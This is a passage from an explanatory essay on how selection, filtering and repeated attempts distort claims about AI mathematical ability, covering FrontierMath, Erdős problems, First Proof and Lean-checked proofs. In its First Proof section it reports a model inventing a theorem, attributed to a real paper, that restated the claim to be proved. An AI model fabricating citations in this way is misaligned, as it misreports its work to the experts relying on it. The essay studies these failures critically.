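In one pass through the questions, the model will miss about 50. If a tester keeps only those 50 and asks them again, the model will score about 50%, because all of them come from the harder group. The same model then appears able to answer only half of all easy questions.

How far the score drops depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. If it always fails the same 50 questions, it will score 0% on the filtered test. If its mistakes are random and it has a 95% chance of getting any question right, it will score about 95% again. Another model with different weak spots might do well on the filtered test even if it is no better overall.

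In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) filtered their questions much more aggressively. They produced 1,145 requests with an impossible premise, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and surrounded the premise with distracting numbers. If a strong model spotted the problem, they had another model rewrite the request to hide it better. The final test contains only requests that fooled the strong model.

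Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, correctly refusing 54.8% of the requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 44.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 14.4%. Those two models had met 100% and 99% of the hidden requirements in the test by Li and colleagues, who did not select questions by whether models failed them. The tasks and marking also differed, so question selection doesn't explain the whole gap. Wu and colleagues say their test exposes weaknesses and doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

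The filter in Humanity's First Exam was milder. To pass it, an original question needed only one wrong answer in 20 tries, four by each of five models. If all five models were right 95% of the time and made errors at random, about 64% of questions would pass by chance. This helps explain how the best models could still score 96% to 98%.

Kelly and colleagues also said that they chose the questions to expose blind spots and that the exam isn't a representative sample of everyday requests. None of the seven models used as filters was among the 18 they tested, and 16 of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. This avoids the worst problem, testing a model on questions chosen because it got them wrong. But the newer models come from the same three companies as the older ones and may share some of their weaknesses.

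As further reassurance, the researchers reported that models did about equally well on the original questions and the variants. This doesn't show how much the filter mattered, because questions of both kinds were included only if a model had failed them. A better check would be to include some questions that met every other requirement but that no model had failed.

### Posting a wrong answer

Social media acts as an unplanned adversarial filter, because people share a model's amusing mistakes and have little reason to share its correct answers. If 10,000 people ask a model an easy question that it gets right 99% of the time, about 100 of them will get a wrong answer, and any of them can post a genuine screenshot of it.

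The same thing happens in reverse with a hard puzzle. If a model solves it only 1% of the time and 10,000 people each try it once, about 100 of them will see it succeed and can announce that AI has solved it. A single screenshot, whether of a failure or a success, doesn't show how often the model gets the question right. Kimi K2.5 got the car wash question right in five of Opper's ten tries, so one person could easily have collected screenshots of both.

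## A private mathematics problem that GPT-5.4 solved once in eleven attempts

One widely reported success in mathematics came with a full count of the tries, because the problem's author published an analysis of all eleven.

Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, wrote the problem for Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to NDTV's *"Deeply Impressed": Polish Researcher Stunned After AI Cracks 20-Year Math Problem*, he had believed for years that AI couldn't handle such tasks. In March 2026 he reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved his problem.

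Naskręcki already had a solution to the problem, though the headline might suggest that mathematicians had been stuck on it for 20 years. NDTV reported that he took nearly 20 years to design the problem and that the reasoning fills 13 pages.

### Who could see the problem

Epoch published two of Tier 4's original 50 problems as samples and kept the other 48 private. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* acknowledges that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to 28 of the private problems and their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20 from OpenAI. *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, on the website Garry's List, placed Naskręcki's problem among those 20, but Epoch's post doesn't specify which group it was in.

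Epoch compared the two groups by testing GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version of the model, on both. It solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those that OpenAI didn't have. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a leak would have produced the opposite pattern.

### How Epoch marked the answer

The models could reason at length and run short Python programs. They then had to submit a Python function that returned the answer within 30 seconds. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gave one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. Epoch asked the models to explain their reasoning but didn't grade the explanations.

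This makes marking quick and objective, but a model can earn the point without doing the work the author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a different Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended reasoning. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

Naskręcki's problem is to compute a sum over a family of algebraic objects, and the answer is a large integer. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki divided the official solution into seven steps, the last of which uses a symmetry to simplify the final calculation. He then scored each of the eleven attempts from Epoch's reports, with help from Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. An attempt earned one point for each step the model found fully and half a point for each step it found partially.

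| What the model submitted | Attempts | Right answers | Scores out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program to compute the answer | 6 | 1 | 2.5, 3, 3, 4, 4.5 and 7 |
| An estimate based on smaller cases | 3 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 and 1 |
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 0.5 and 2.5 |

The successful attempt was the only one that found all seven steps, so it doesn't seem to have reached the right number by a shortcut. The scores are only approximate, however. For all ten failures, they are half a point or a full point lower than Naskręcki's step-by-step table implies. He also gives the average score for the attempts that submitted programs as 3.4, but this leaves out the successful one, which would raise the average to 4.0. Neither mistake changes which attempt did best.

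### One of eleven, or the eleventh?

GPT-5.4 started each of the eleven attempts from scratch, under the same conditions and with no memory of the others. Naskręcki labels them "Iter 1" to "Iter 10" and "Final", and the right answer came from "Final", so a reader could easily get the false impression that the model learned from its ten failures.

Epoch reports that it ran GPT-5.4 on the whole of Tier 4 ten additional times, and that the model solved Naskręcki's problem in one of these runs. The other attempt was presumably the model's ordinary scored run. Epoch was repeating the entire tier to measure a quantity called pass@10, so it had no reason to stop when one problem was solved, and the count is one success in eleven attempts whichever attempt succeeded.

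*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a question is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If GPT-5.4's true success rate on this problem was 1/11, it had about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in eleven attempts. At a rate of 2%, it still had a 20% chance, so one success is compatible with very different levels of reliability. If the number of attempts was fixed at eleven in advance, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.2% to 41%. A model at the bottom of this range would need about 430 attempts on average to solve the problem once, while one at the top would need two or three.

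The formula applies to one problem at a time. Across a whole test, extra attempts help only with problems that a model sometimes gets right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, one on the ChatGPT website and one on Epoch's usual system. It solved four of them both times, so its pass@2 was eight problems out of 48.

More attempts eventually stop helping much. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that over 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, the share of problems solved at least once (pass@k) seemed to level off below 50%. If GPT-5 had had a 5% chance on every problem, that share would have reached about 81%, so it must have had almost no chance of solving many of them.

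### Stopping at the first success

If Naskręcki had instead tried his problem on a chatbot every evening and announced the result as soon as it got the right answer, he would eventually have had a success to announce whether *p* was 41% or 0.2%. Stopping at the first success is a form of selection, because it guarantees that the last attempt is a success.

An honest count of the failures would fix most of this. The probability that the first success comes on the eleventh attempt is *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰, and the probability of exactly one success in a fixed eleven attempts is 11*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰. The factor of 11 cancels when comparing two values of *p*, so both results give the same likelihood ratio. Either result is about 2.1 times as likely with a success rate of 1/11 as with a rate of 2%. If he had announced only that the chatbot solved the problem, and would have kept trying until it did, the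 ratio would be 1.

Epoch didn't stop early, but which problem became news still depended partly on which one was solved. By the end of these tests, models had solved 20 of the 48 private problems at least once, so 29 were unsolved before GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's. Ten more runs meant 290 new attempts at those 29. Even if GPT-5.4 had only a 1% chance on each attempt, it would have had about a 95% chance of solving at least one, and journalists could have written about whichever one it was. GPT-5.4's real success rate on Naskręcki's problem may therefore be lower than 1/11.

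### Why the model probably didn't guess

Selection can't plausibly explain a correct guess at a large integer, though it can make a success with a 1% chance look impressive. Naskręcki kept the answer secret. If it were about five billion, and a model could estimate it to within 7%, there would be about 700 million possible integers, and even 290 random guesses among them would have less than one chance in two million of including the right one.

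The failed attempts show how well this kind of answer prevents guesses from being marked correct. The three estimates were 6.4% to 6.8% too high, which is quite close, but Epoch gave them no credit. The two attempts that answered zero mistakenly took one part of the answer being zero to mean that there was nothing to count. If the right answer had been zero, both would have earned the point through faulty reasoning. A bulletproof problem should therefore not have an answer like 0 or 1.

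If a model works through all seven steps and gets the same large integer as the author, the answer key is also less likely to contain a mistake.

One right answer out of eleven is good evidence that GPT-5.4 could do this mathematics at least occasionally. But it was far from reliable, and it couldn't identify which attempt had worked. It expressed serious doubts in all eleven, and described the correct result as "our best guess". According to Naskręcki, one reason for the doubts was that it couldn't run its program on the full-sized problem during the session.

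A mathematician without the answer key would have had trouble choosing between the eleven results. Agreement between attempts could have misled them, since two attempts gave zero and three gave nearly the same wrong estimate. Repeated attempts are most useful when someone can easily check each answer, as with a computer-checked proof. Without such a check, a user needs the consistency that Kelly and colleagues measured on easy questions. If each attempt had a 1 in 11 chance of being right, four attempts would all be right only about once in 15,000 times.

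### What happened on the rest of Tier 4

Epoch ran GPT-5.4 eleven times on 48 problems, so the attempts at Naskręcki's problem were only 11 of 528. GPT-5.4's pass@10 on the whole tier was 38%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored the same in a single run. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 31% and the previous record had been 19%. These results would have shown rapid progress even if GPT-5.4 had failed Naskręcki's problem every time.

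In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revised version of its FrontierMath benchmark after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 Tier 4 problems as corrected and seven as removed, leaving 43, two of them public. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no point if the answer key is wrong, so some of the earlier failures may have been caused by Epoch's errors.

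Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the revision raised all the models' scores but left their order similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on Tier 4 with 88%. Some of the jump from 38% therefore came from better questions and answer keys rather than better models.

The next record came on the revised version, so the corrections don't explain it. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model's score as 97.6%, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 41 private problems, 97.6% means 40 right. OpenAI reports the best score across all levels of reasoning effort. This is another kind of selection, but on a test this size it would normally add only a few points.

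OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't explain the score either. If OpenAI still had access to no more than 28 of the 41 problems, at least 13 were new to it, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of those.

According to the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated after Astra solved the only problem that no model had solved before. Each problem had therefore been solved by at least one model, which is a weaker standard than one model solving all of them in one run. But Astra's own score came very close to the stronger standard.

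Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that last problem, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was quite close to his own. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch wrote that AI might take decades to solve some of the problems, but 量子位 pointed out that it took 14 months.

In March, GPT-5.4's one solution to Naskręcki's problem correctly suggested that models were beginning to solve mathematics of this difficulty. But one success in eleven attempts was also consistent with a model that would almost never succeed again. Only the later results on the whole tier showed that models could now solve nearly all such problems, including ones that OpenAI had never been given.

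## Open and unpublished research problems: the Erdős claims and First Proof

Naskręcki knew the answer to his problem before GPT-5.4 tried it. An open problem has no known solution, so a model cannot have memorised one. But someone first has to make sure the problem really is open.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, some with cash prizes. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website that collects them and marks each as open or solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom built it for his own use and thought perhaps nobody else would visit.

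In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil later deleted the post. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

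Sellke was describing a website, but Weil made a claim about the whole of mathematics, for which the website was a poor basis. Between January 2024 and August 2025, Bloom changed 111 problems on the site from open to solved, in some cases because someone had rediscovered or verified a proof that was years old.

By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references, and Weil, not the model, presented the solutions as new. Some critics overstated the mistake, including Olson (2025), who wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had regurgitated answers from the internet "as its own". Finding a paper that the list's keeper has missed is useful to mathematicians, although it takes a different skill from writing a proof.

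### The Erdős problems that AI did solve

Two enthusiasts in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, soon made a similar mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

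On 4 January 2026, less than three months after Weil's post, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. The pair had learned that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they misrepresented the problem as easier. Someone who had described it as unsolved might have concluded that the model couldn't solve it.

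In January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a larger search, covering 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The team's system solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Describing all 13 as new would have repeated Weil's mistake.

Even a correct count of solved problems can mislead. In May, another DeepMind team announced that its system had resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine results were separate statements from only seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously solved. One of the other three concerned the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. The system had disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remained open.

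On 20 May, OpenAI announced a much more important result. In 1946 Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and most mathematicians believed the conjecture. An unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

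The correction in October showed only that Weil's claim was false. It did not show that language models were limited to finding old proofs, and they soon wrote new ones. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques, but they count the unit distance problem and two others among the famous problems of their fields.

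### First Proof's first round

A mathematician can avoid confusion about whether a problem is open by using one that they have solved but not published. Eleven mathematicians did this in February 2026 with *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions from their own research, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. They already had proofs of about five pages or less, which they posted online in encrypted form, much as a puzzle's author might post a hash. AI companies and the public then had about a week to try the questions before the mathematicians released the answers on 13 February.

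Harvey (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* that OpenAI first claimed an unreleased model had solved six of the problems, then withdrew one and said that at least five solutions were probably right. Publicly available models such as ChatGPT and Gemini had solved only two. The problems' authors had already solved all of them, so "impossible" is inaccurate. Many were lemmas, intermediate steps in a longer proof, and weren't important enough to publish separately.

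Eight of the ten questions asked whether something was true, possible or necessary. A model could have guessed the right answer to about four of these, so the result depended on whether its proofs were correct. A program could check GPT-5.4's answer to Naskręcki's problem against one large integer, but only an expert could mark these proofs. The organisers had no formal grading scheme and said the questions shouldn't count as a benchmark yet. According to Harvard University, the entrants solved at least six problems between them, but some solutions were nearly impossible to check.

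Nobody could verify how much people had helped, either. OpenAI said it had not suggested proof strategies to the model, but its experts had reviewed the model's work and asked for more detail on some answers. An expert who asks for more detail at a weak step may reveal where the gap is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the effort a "chaotic sprint" whose methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

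Human help also makes it hard to compare OpenAI's five with the public models' two. In their preliminary tests, the organisers gave public models one try per question and chose not to go back and forth with them, though they expected that doing so would produce better answers. Some of the gap may come from how the models were used rather than from OpenAI having a stronger model.

To limit leaks, the organisers turned off the setting that let AI companies train on their conversations, but they knew that Google would still keep the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. They also tested about 20 questions on the models before choosing ten, partly to find the boundary between what the models could and couldn't solve. The share of these ten that a model solved therefore doesn't show how it would do on a random sample of mathematicians' lemmas.

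### The second round

For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians contributed problems that they had solved in at most eight pages and never made public. They agreed not to discuss them with any AI system, except through a service that kept no data.
2. Each contributor wrote a statement in advance, explaining what was new in the proof and how hard the problem was.
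3. Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran four AI systems on their own cloud account. Each system received all ten problems and had 24 hours to solve them without human help.
4. The organisers hid the systems' names behind animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each solution to two or three of 30 expert referees.
5. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. The editors then settled on one verdict, and either of the top two ratings was a pass.

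One entrant was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and have them check or improve their answers.

| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
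| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 |

Together, the systems gave passing answers to seven of the ten problems. Castelvecchi ranked UCLA's system ahead of OpenAI's, but each gave passing answers to five, and OpenAI's cost about a fortieth as much.

Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best score as "six or seven". The score is uncertain because errors in OpenAI's service kept ProofCouncil from producing anything for Problem 6. Two other systems built on the same model solved that problem flawlessly, so the organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too. Momus also had technical faults that corrupted at least four of its calls to the model. A low score can therefore reflect software faults as well as weak mathematics.

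### What it took to pass

The referees' reports show that these scores involved a lot of judgement. Problem 3 was to determine for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality always holds, and nobody knows the complete answer. The contributors had proved it for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil missed this connection, but it proved the inequality for other values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and showed that it fails for every other value between 1/3 and 1. The referees judged the work correct and new, and the editors passed it. That seems fair, although a stricter marker could have failed it for being incomplete.

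Problem 2 shows that an unpublished question can be related to published work. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently settled an old question about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof, he wrote a variant that the published theorem didn't directly answer. He expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

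Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places and used the same letters as labels. Neither ProofCouncil nor UCLA's system cited it. Adapting the proof still took real mathematical work, but far less than finding it from scratch.

The referees also caught mistakes that a less expert marker might have missed. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro easily deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the one the model invented was essentially the statement it was supposed to prove.

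The time contributors had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Guth had spent roughly two weeks on Problem 4, working on it about a third of the time, and no system made substantial progress. Problem 6 took two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort, and two of the three systems that submitted a solution solved it flawlessly. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature.

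### Criticisms of the second round

The test had no human baseline, although Castelvecchi's headline was that humans outperformed AI. The contributors had solved all ten problems because they had chosen problems they could solve, and they had spent between a few hours and several months on them. A fair comparison would give the problems to other mathematicians for 24 hours. Few people could do well in ten different fields, so the best AI system might easily have won.

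The test also covered only publicly available systems, which excluded Google's specialised mathematics system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Barreto said he would have liked the test to include the companies' internal models, to find out what the strongest AI could do. The rule made sense because the organisers wanted to inform mathematicians about tools available to them, but it means the scores were not an upper limit on AI's ability in June 2026.

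The contributors also lightly screened the problems before the test by trying them on several public models with a 30-minute limit. Those models solved none of the final ten. But the organisers dropped only two problems, both because a model had led them to a published result that made the problem too easy. The screening also didn't include GPT-5.5 Pro, the model behind the three best systems.

With only ten problems and one run per system, luck could have affected the results a lot. If the ten were a random sample of similar problems, ProofCouncil's six passes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Larger tests would be expensive because experts have to mark every new solution by hand.

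### Nine out of ten in October

The third round followed in October 2026. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems that each got one attempt at ten new problems. This time the referees marked correctness separately from writing and citations, and a system could lose points for a wrong solution.

First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems and that Astra alone solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores: four for MerLean, another harness built on Astra; three for Anthropic's Siege; and none for Humanize, which is built on a model that anyone can download. Siege declined to answer five problems. It also ran on Claude Opus 5.5, not Anthropic's stronger Fable model, so its score doesn't measure the company's best AI.

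First Proof concluded that the leading systems had improved, because ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than before. ProofCouncil's gain counts Problem 6, which it never submitted in June. A gain of two on ten problems is weak evidence of improvement. If a system had a 60% chance of solving each problem in both rounds, it would solve at least two more in the second round about a quarter of the time. The new problems may also have been easier or harder than the old ones. Astra's results on FrontierMath are much better evidence that the models had improved.

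### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof instead of relying on referees. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier results or a short list of basic assumptions. A proof that relies on "standard arguments" or on an invented theorem, as some did in First Proof, won't pass.

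People still have to check that a formal statement matches the intended problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days later that 42% of them came with complete Lean proofs. At that point nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, and a valid proof of the wrong statement would still have passed Lean's check.

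The best-known computer-checked proof by AI is of the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

The sum makes sense only for some values of *s*, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathematicians can learn a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed from where these other zeros lie.

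*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with internal Claude models and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Neither memory nor lenient marking can explain this success, since nobody had a proof before and the Lean kernel applies the same rules to every proof. The statement is short and famous, so experts can easily check that the Lean version is the right one. Failed attempts beforehand don't make a proof any less valid, whereas a model that answers a riddle correctly on its hundredth try may have guessed.

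### How many problems, and with how much help?

A single important proof doesn't show how many other problems the model could solve. To measure this for Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and for which a human's solution could have been published in a high-level journal. They gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and no human help, and required a proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

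Because of a mistake about prices, Astra had a larger budget than Adamczewski and Bloom intended. With the extra money, it disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem". This was probably the most newsworthy result of the test, but it cost $405, which was over the intended budget, so they left it out of the score and reported it separately.

They also gave Astra more attempts under less uniform conditions. Across all its attempts, it solved both of the conjectures it had originally solved every time, one in six attempts and the other in four. It solved three more at least once, but all 172 completed attempts at 56 others failed. Unlike GPT-5.4 with Naskręcki's problem, Astra could reliably solve some of these problems, and extra attempts at most of the others didn't help.

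Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, none of which any mathematician had solved before. It might also have found other correct arguments that it couldn't write out in Lean, because Lean's library lacked results they relied on. The score shows that the model could solve a few important open problems by itself, but it provides very little evidence of how well the model reasons on easier ones.

OpenAI's October release covered far more problems. Leech and colleagues reported that the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI claimed that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions. That is about 234 solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried. Most of the other results were special cases. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research mathematics. Without the figure of 4,000, readers would have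 known that AI had solved hundreds of problems, but not that it had failed to fully solve most of those it tried.

A computer-checked proof also doesn't show who had the ideas. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists human contribution, novelty and significance as things that need separate evidence. Alpöge, an expert mathematician, guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof therefore shows what Claude could do with Alpöge's guidance, but not whether it could have succeeded with a less expert partner or alone.

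A full record of the prompts and replies would help answer this. The First Proof organisers publish such logs for every system they test, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 372 results.

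## How to weigh an anecdote against a systematic evaluation

Few announcements include a full record of the prompts and replies, so readers usually have to judge a success from a short post. They can use the likelihood ratio to estimate how far the post should change their minds and how much more they would learn from a systematic evaluation.

### One success, worked through

Suppose that a new model is one of two kinds. A broad model solves 90% of puzzles like the one in the post, and a narrow model solves 20% of them. Before seeing the post, a reader thinks the two are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The tester wrote a new puzzle, fixed the answer key, asked the model once and would have reported the result either way. The model got it right. The likelihood ratio is

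0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5

so the odds are now 4.5 to 1, and the probability that the model is broad is 4.5 / 5.5 ≈ 82%.

Now suppose there was a 30% chance that the model had memorised the answer, in which case either kind of model would get it right. A broad model succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, and a narrow one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The ratio between them falls to about 2.1, and the probability that the model is broad falls to 68%.

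Selection can do even more damage. Suppose that the model can't have memorised anything, but the tester tried ten unrelated puzzles and posted one success without mentioning the other nine results. The tester would have had a success to post unless the model failed all ten puzzles. A broad model would almost never do that, and a narrow one would do it only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. The ratio is therefore

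(1 − 0.1¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 1.1

which gives a probability of 53%. The puzzle was new and the answer was right, but the reader has learned almost nothing.

If the same tester had reported all ten results, and the model had solved nine of the puzzles, the ratio would be

(0.9 / 0.2)⁹ × (0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 95,000

The number of possible orders cancels out, as it does with GPT-5.4's eleven attempts. The tester's only extra work was writing down the other results.

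### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 95,000 holds only if the ten puzzles are independent. If they all relied on one trick, so that a model would solve either all of them or none, ten right answers would give a ratio of 4.5, the same as one right answer. If they fell into three groups, each with its own trick, ten right answers would give 4.5³ ≈ 91.

The 90% and 20% are also assumptions. If a narrow model could solve 60% of such puzzles, one success would give a ratio of only 1.5, and nine successes in ten puzzles would give about 10. Two people who disagree about what a success shows may disagree about how often a narrow model would succeed. A tester can't measure that rate with one new puzzle, but can estimate it by giving many puzzles to many models.

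The ratio also compares only the two kinds of model. A score of nine out of ten practically rules out a model that solves 20% of such puzzles, but it is only about 1.4 times as likely from a model that solves 90% as from one that solves 80%. "Broad" here means only that the model is good at puzzles like these.

An impressive success can have a ratio near 1 if the problems are the wrong difficulty. In 2025, AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that this revealed little about progress because, by bad luck, the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. A slightly improved system and a greatly improved one could easily have got the same score.

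### One failure

The same method works for a reported failure. A broad model fails 10% of such puzzles and a narrow one fails 80%, so one failure in a fair test favours the view that the model is narrow by 8 to 1. With these numbers, a failure is stronger evidence than a success, because a broad model seldom fails.

But a model can also fail because the answer key is wrong, the wording is misleading or the service times out. If there is a 30% chance of a fault that would make either kind of model fail, the failure favours the model being narrow by only about 2.3 to 1. The table gives the probability that the model is broad, starting from a prior of 50%.

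| | After a reported success | After a reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| One fair test | 82% | 11% |
| One test, with a 30% chance of a memorised answer (for a success) or a fault (for a failure) | 68% | 30% |
| Ten puzzles, only one result reported | 53% | 39% |

If the tester had searched through 100 puzzles, a broad model would almost certainly have failed at least one, and the reported failure would leave the probability at 50%.

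Faulty elicitation can hide a lot of a model's ability. The post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that OpenAI reported a score of over 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini when it prompted the model to use Python. With Epoch's software, the same model solved 11%. Someone who tried a few problems in an ordinary chat window, as the post's writer did, might have underestimated the model even more.

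Some failures persist even with good elicitation. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* reported that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though people get that question wrong too. Epoch AI compared such mistakes to human cognitive biases and said they seemed to be getting harder to find. It considered them useful mainly as a check on claims that AI is infallible, and suspected that a model doing a longer, real task would be more likely to catch its own mistake. That is plausible but untested, and a chatbot user who asks one question and acts on the answer gives the model no chance to correct itself.

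### The case against benchmarks

A systematic evaluation reports all its results, which deals with the worst problem in these calculations, but it has other problems that some critics think are just as serious. The essay *Line Goes Up?* (2025), originally a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores are a very poor guide to how well models would do on other tasks.

The essay argues by analogy with IQ tests. Coaching raises people's scores but makes those scores worse at predicting how they will do at anything else. Developers can adapt a model to a test far more thoroughly than a teacher can coach a pupil, and a high score brings them publicity. The essay also cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the fixed, public physics questions but only 26% of newly generated ones. Contamination could explain the gap, but the new questions may also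 have been harder.

A developer can tune a model to a test without seeing its questions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that a task precise enough for a program to mark is also precise enough for a developer to train on. Their example is a model that always gives an answer, even if it is only a guess. This raises its score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it less useful to a doctor.

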